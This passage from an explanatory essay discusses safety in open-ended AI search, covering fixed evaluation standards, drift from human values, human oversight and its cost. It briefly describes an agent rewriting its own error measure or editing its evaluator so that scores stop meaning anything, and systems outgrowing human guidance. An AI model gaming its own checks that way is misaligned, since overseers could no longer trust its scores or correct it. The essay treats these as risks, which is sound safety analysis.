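Changing standards are a bigger problem. If an agent could rewrite its measure of prediction error while studying its own output, it could make almost anything count as progress. The definition rules this out by requiring observers to fix the measure in advance. AlphaGo avoided this problem because the rules of Go determined who had won. Absolute Zero uses the Python interpreter as a similar outside check. No such check exists for whether a theorem is interesting or an essay is worth reading.

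Hughes and colleagues suggest that if all reasonable observers came to predict roughly as an ideal reasoner would, they would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. But that could take a very long time, and observers who predict equally well can still care about different things. One might want to predict which theorems have practical uses, and another which have short proofs.

A system that follows its own judgement could drift away from what people value, and researchers may not notice. Gangloff points out that exploring agents either define what is interesting relative to themselves or take the definition from a foundation model, without checking it against what people choose. Hughes and colleagues worry that a system exploring all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems, and that one exploring proteins might produce useless ones. Iacob and colleagues cite evidence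 of drift in models that reward themselves, and use human labels to guard against it in the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) proposes an experiment that could help measure how predictable an open-ended search is. Researchers would run it for a while, copy it several times, and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies ended up far apart, the designers would know that their initial choices gave them little control over the outcome.

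### Why keep a human anchor?

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective (what a designer wants), the explicit incentives (what drives the search) and the agent incentives (what the resulting agents pursue). In an ordinary search, the first two are close. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentives are closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something good.

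Evolution shows how much an ideal objective, an explicit incentive and the resulting desires can differ. Suppose evolution's ideal objective had been to produce intelligence that benefits others. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet it led to human minds. Those minds have their own desires, which once helped people reproduce but no longer always do. For example, people use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

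Even if open-endedness only moves the objective, designers have much less control over the result. They still write the rules, but Ecoffet and colleagues compare their role to regulating an economy rather than designing a product.

Less control is not always bad. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including art, justice and love, depends on people doing more than maximizing their number of offspring. A search that held its agents strictly to its original incentive might prevent the most valuable results. But evolution had no designer whose wishes could be frustrated, whereas AI developers have to live with what their systems do.

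Hughes and colleagues therefore give human observers priority where safety is concerned. An advanced system with a better memory than ours might keep finding its own work new and learnable long after people had stopped understanding it. People could then no longer guide the system. Hughes and colleagues suggest building systems that explain their discoveries and alert people to unexpected ones, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

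The history of breeding gives some reason for optimism. Wolves and foxes didn't evolve to suit people, but people bred wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. Interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone worse. Australians introduced cane toads to control a pest, but the toads did great damage and failed to control it. These cases suggest that it's easier to select among the products of an open-ended process than to predict the effects of changing the process itself.

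*Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends keeping the agent separate from its evaluator for now, because a score is no longer evidence once the agent can edit whatever produces it. The post says that truly recursive improvement would require the system to make its own tests harder without becoming able to cheat on them, and that no public system does this yet. The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes fairly close but still relies on human labels.

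The main drawback of human judgement is its cost. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could choose which candidates reproduce, change the incentives during a run or stop a dangerous agent, but warn that this can be far too expensive. They propose studying which kinds of human input have the most effect, and whether models trained on human preferences could replace some of it.

Occasional checks would take less human effort. In a search that produces 1,000 candidates, people could inspect up to ten candidates after the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on up to the 512th. These ten inspections would require at most 100 judgements instead of 1,000. But nobody would check the last 488 candidates, and by then the search might have drifted furthest from what people wanted. Evenly spaced inspections would require the same number of judgements and leave no gap longer than 100 candidates, though they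 would catch early mistakes later.
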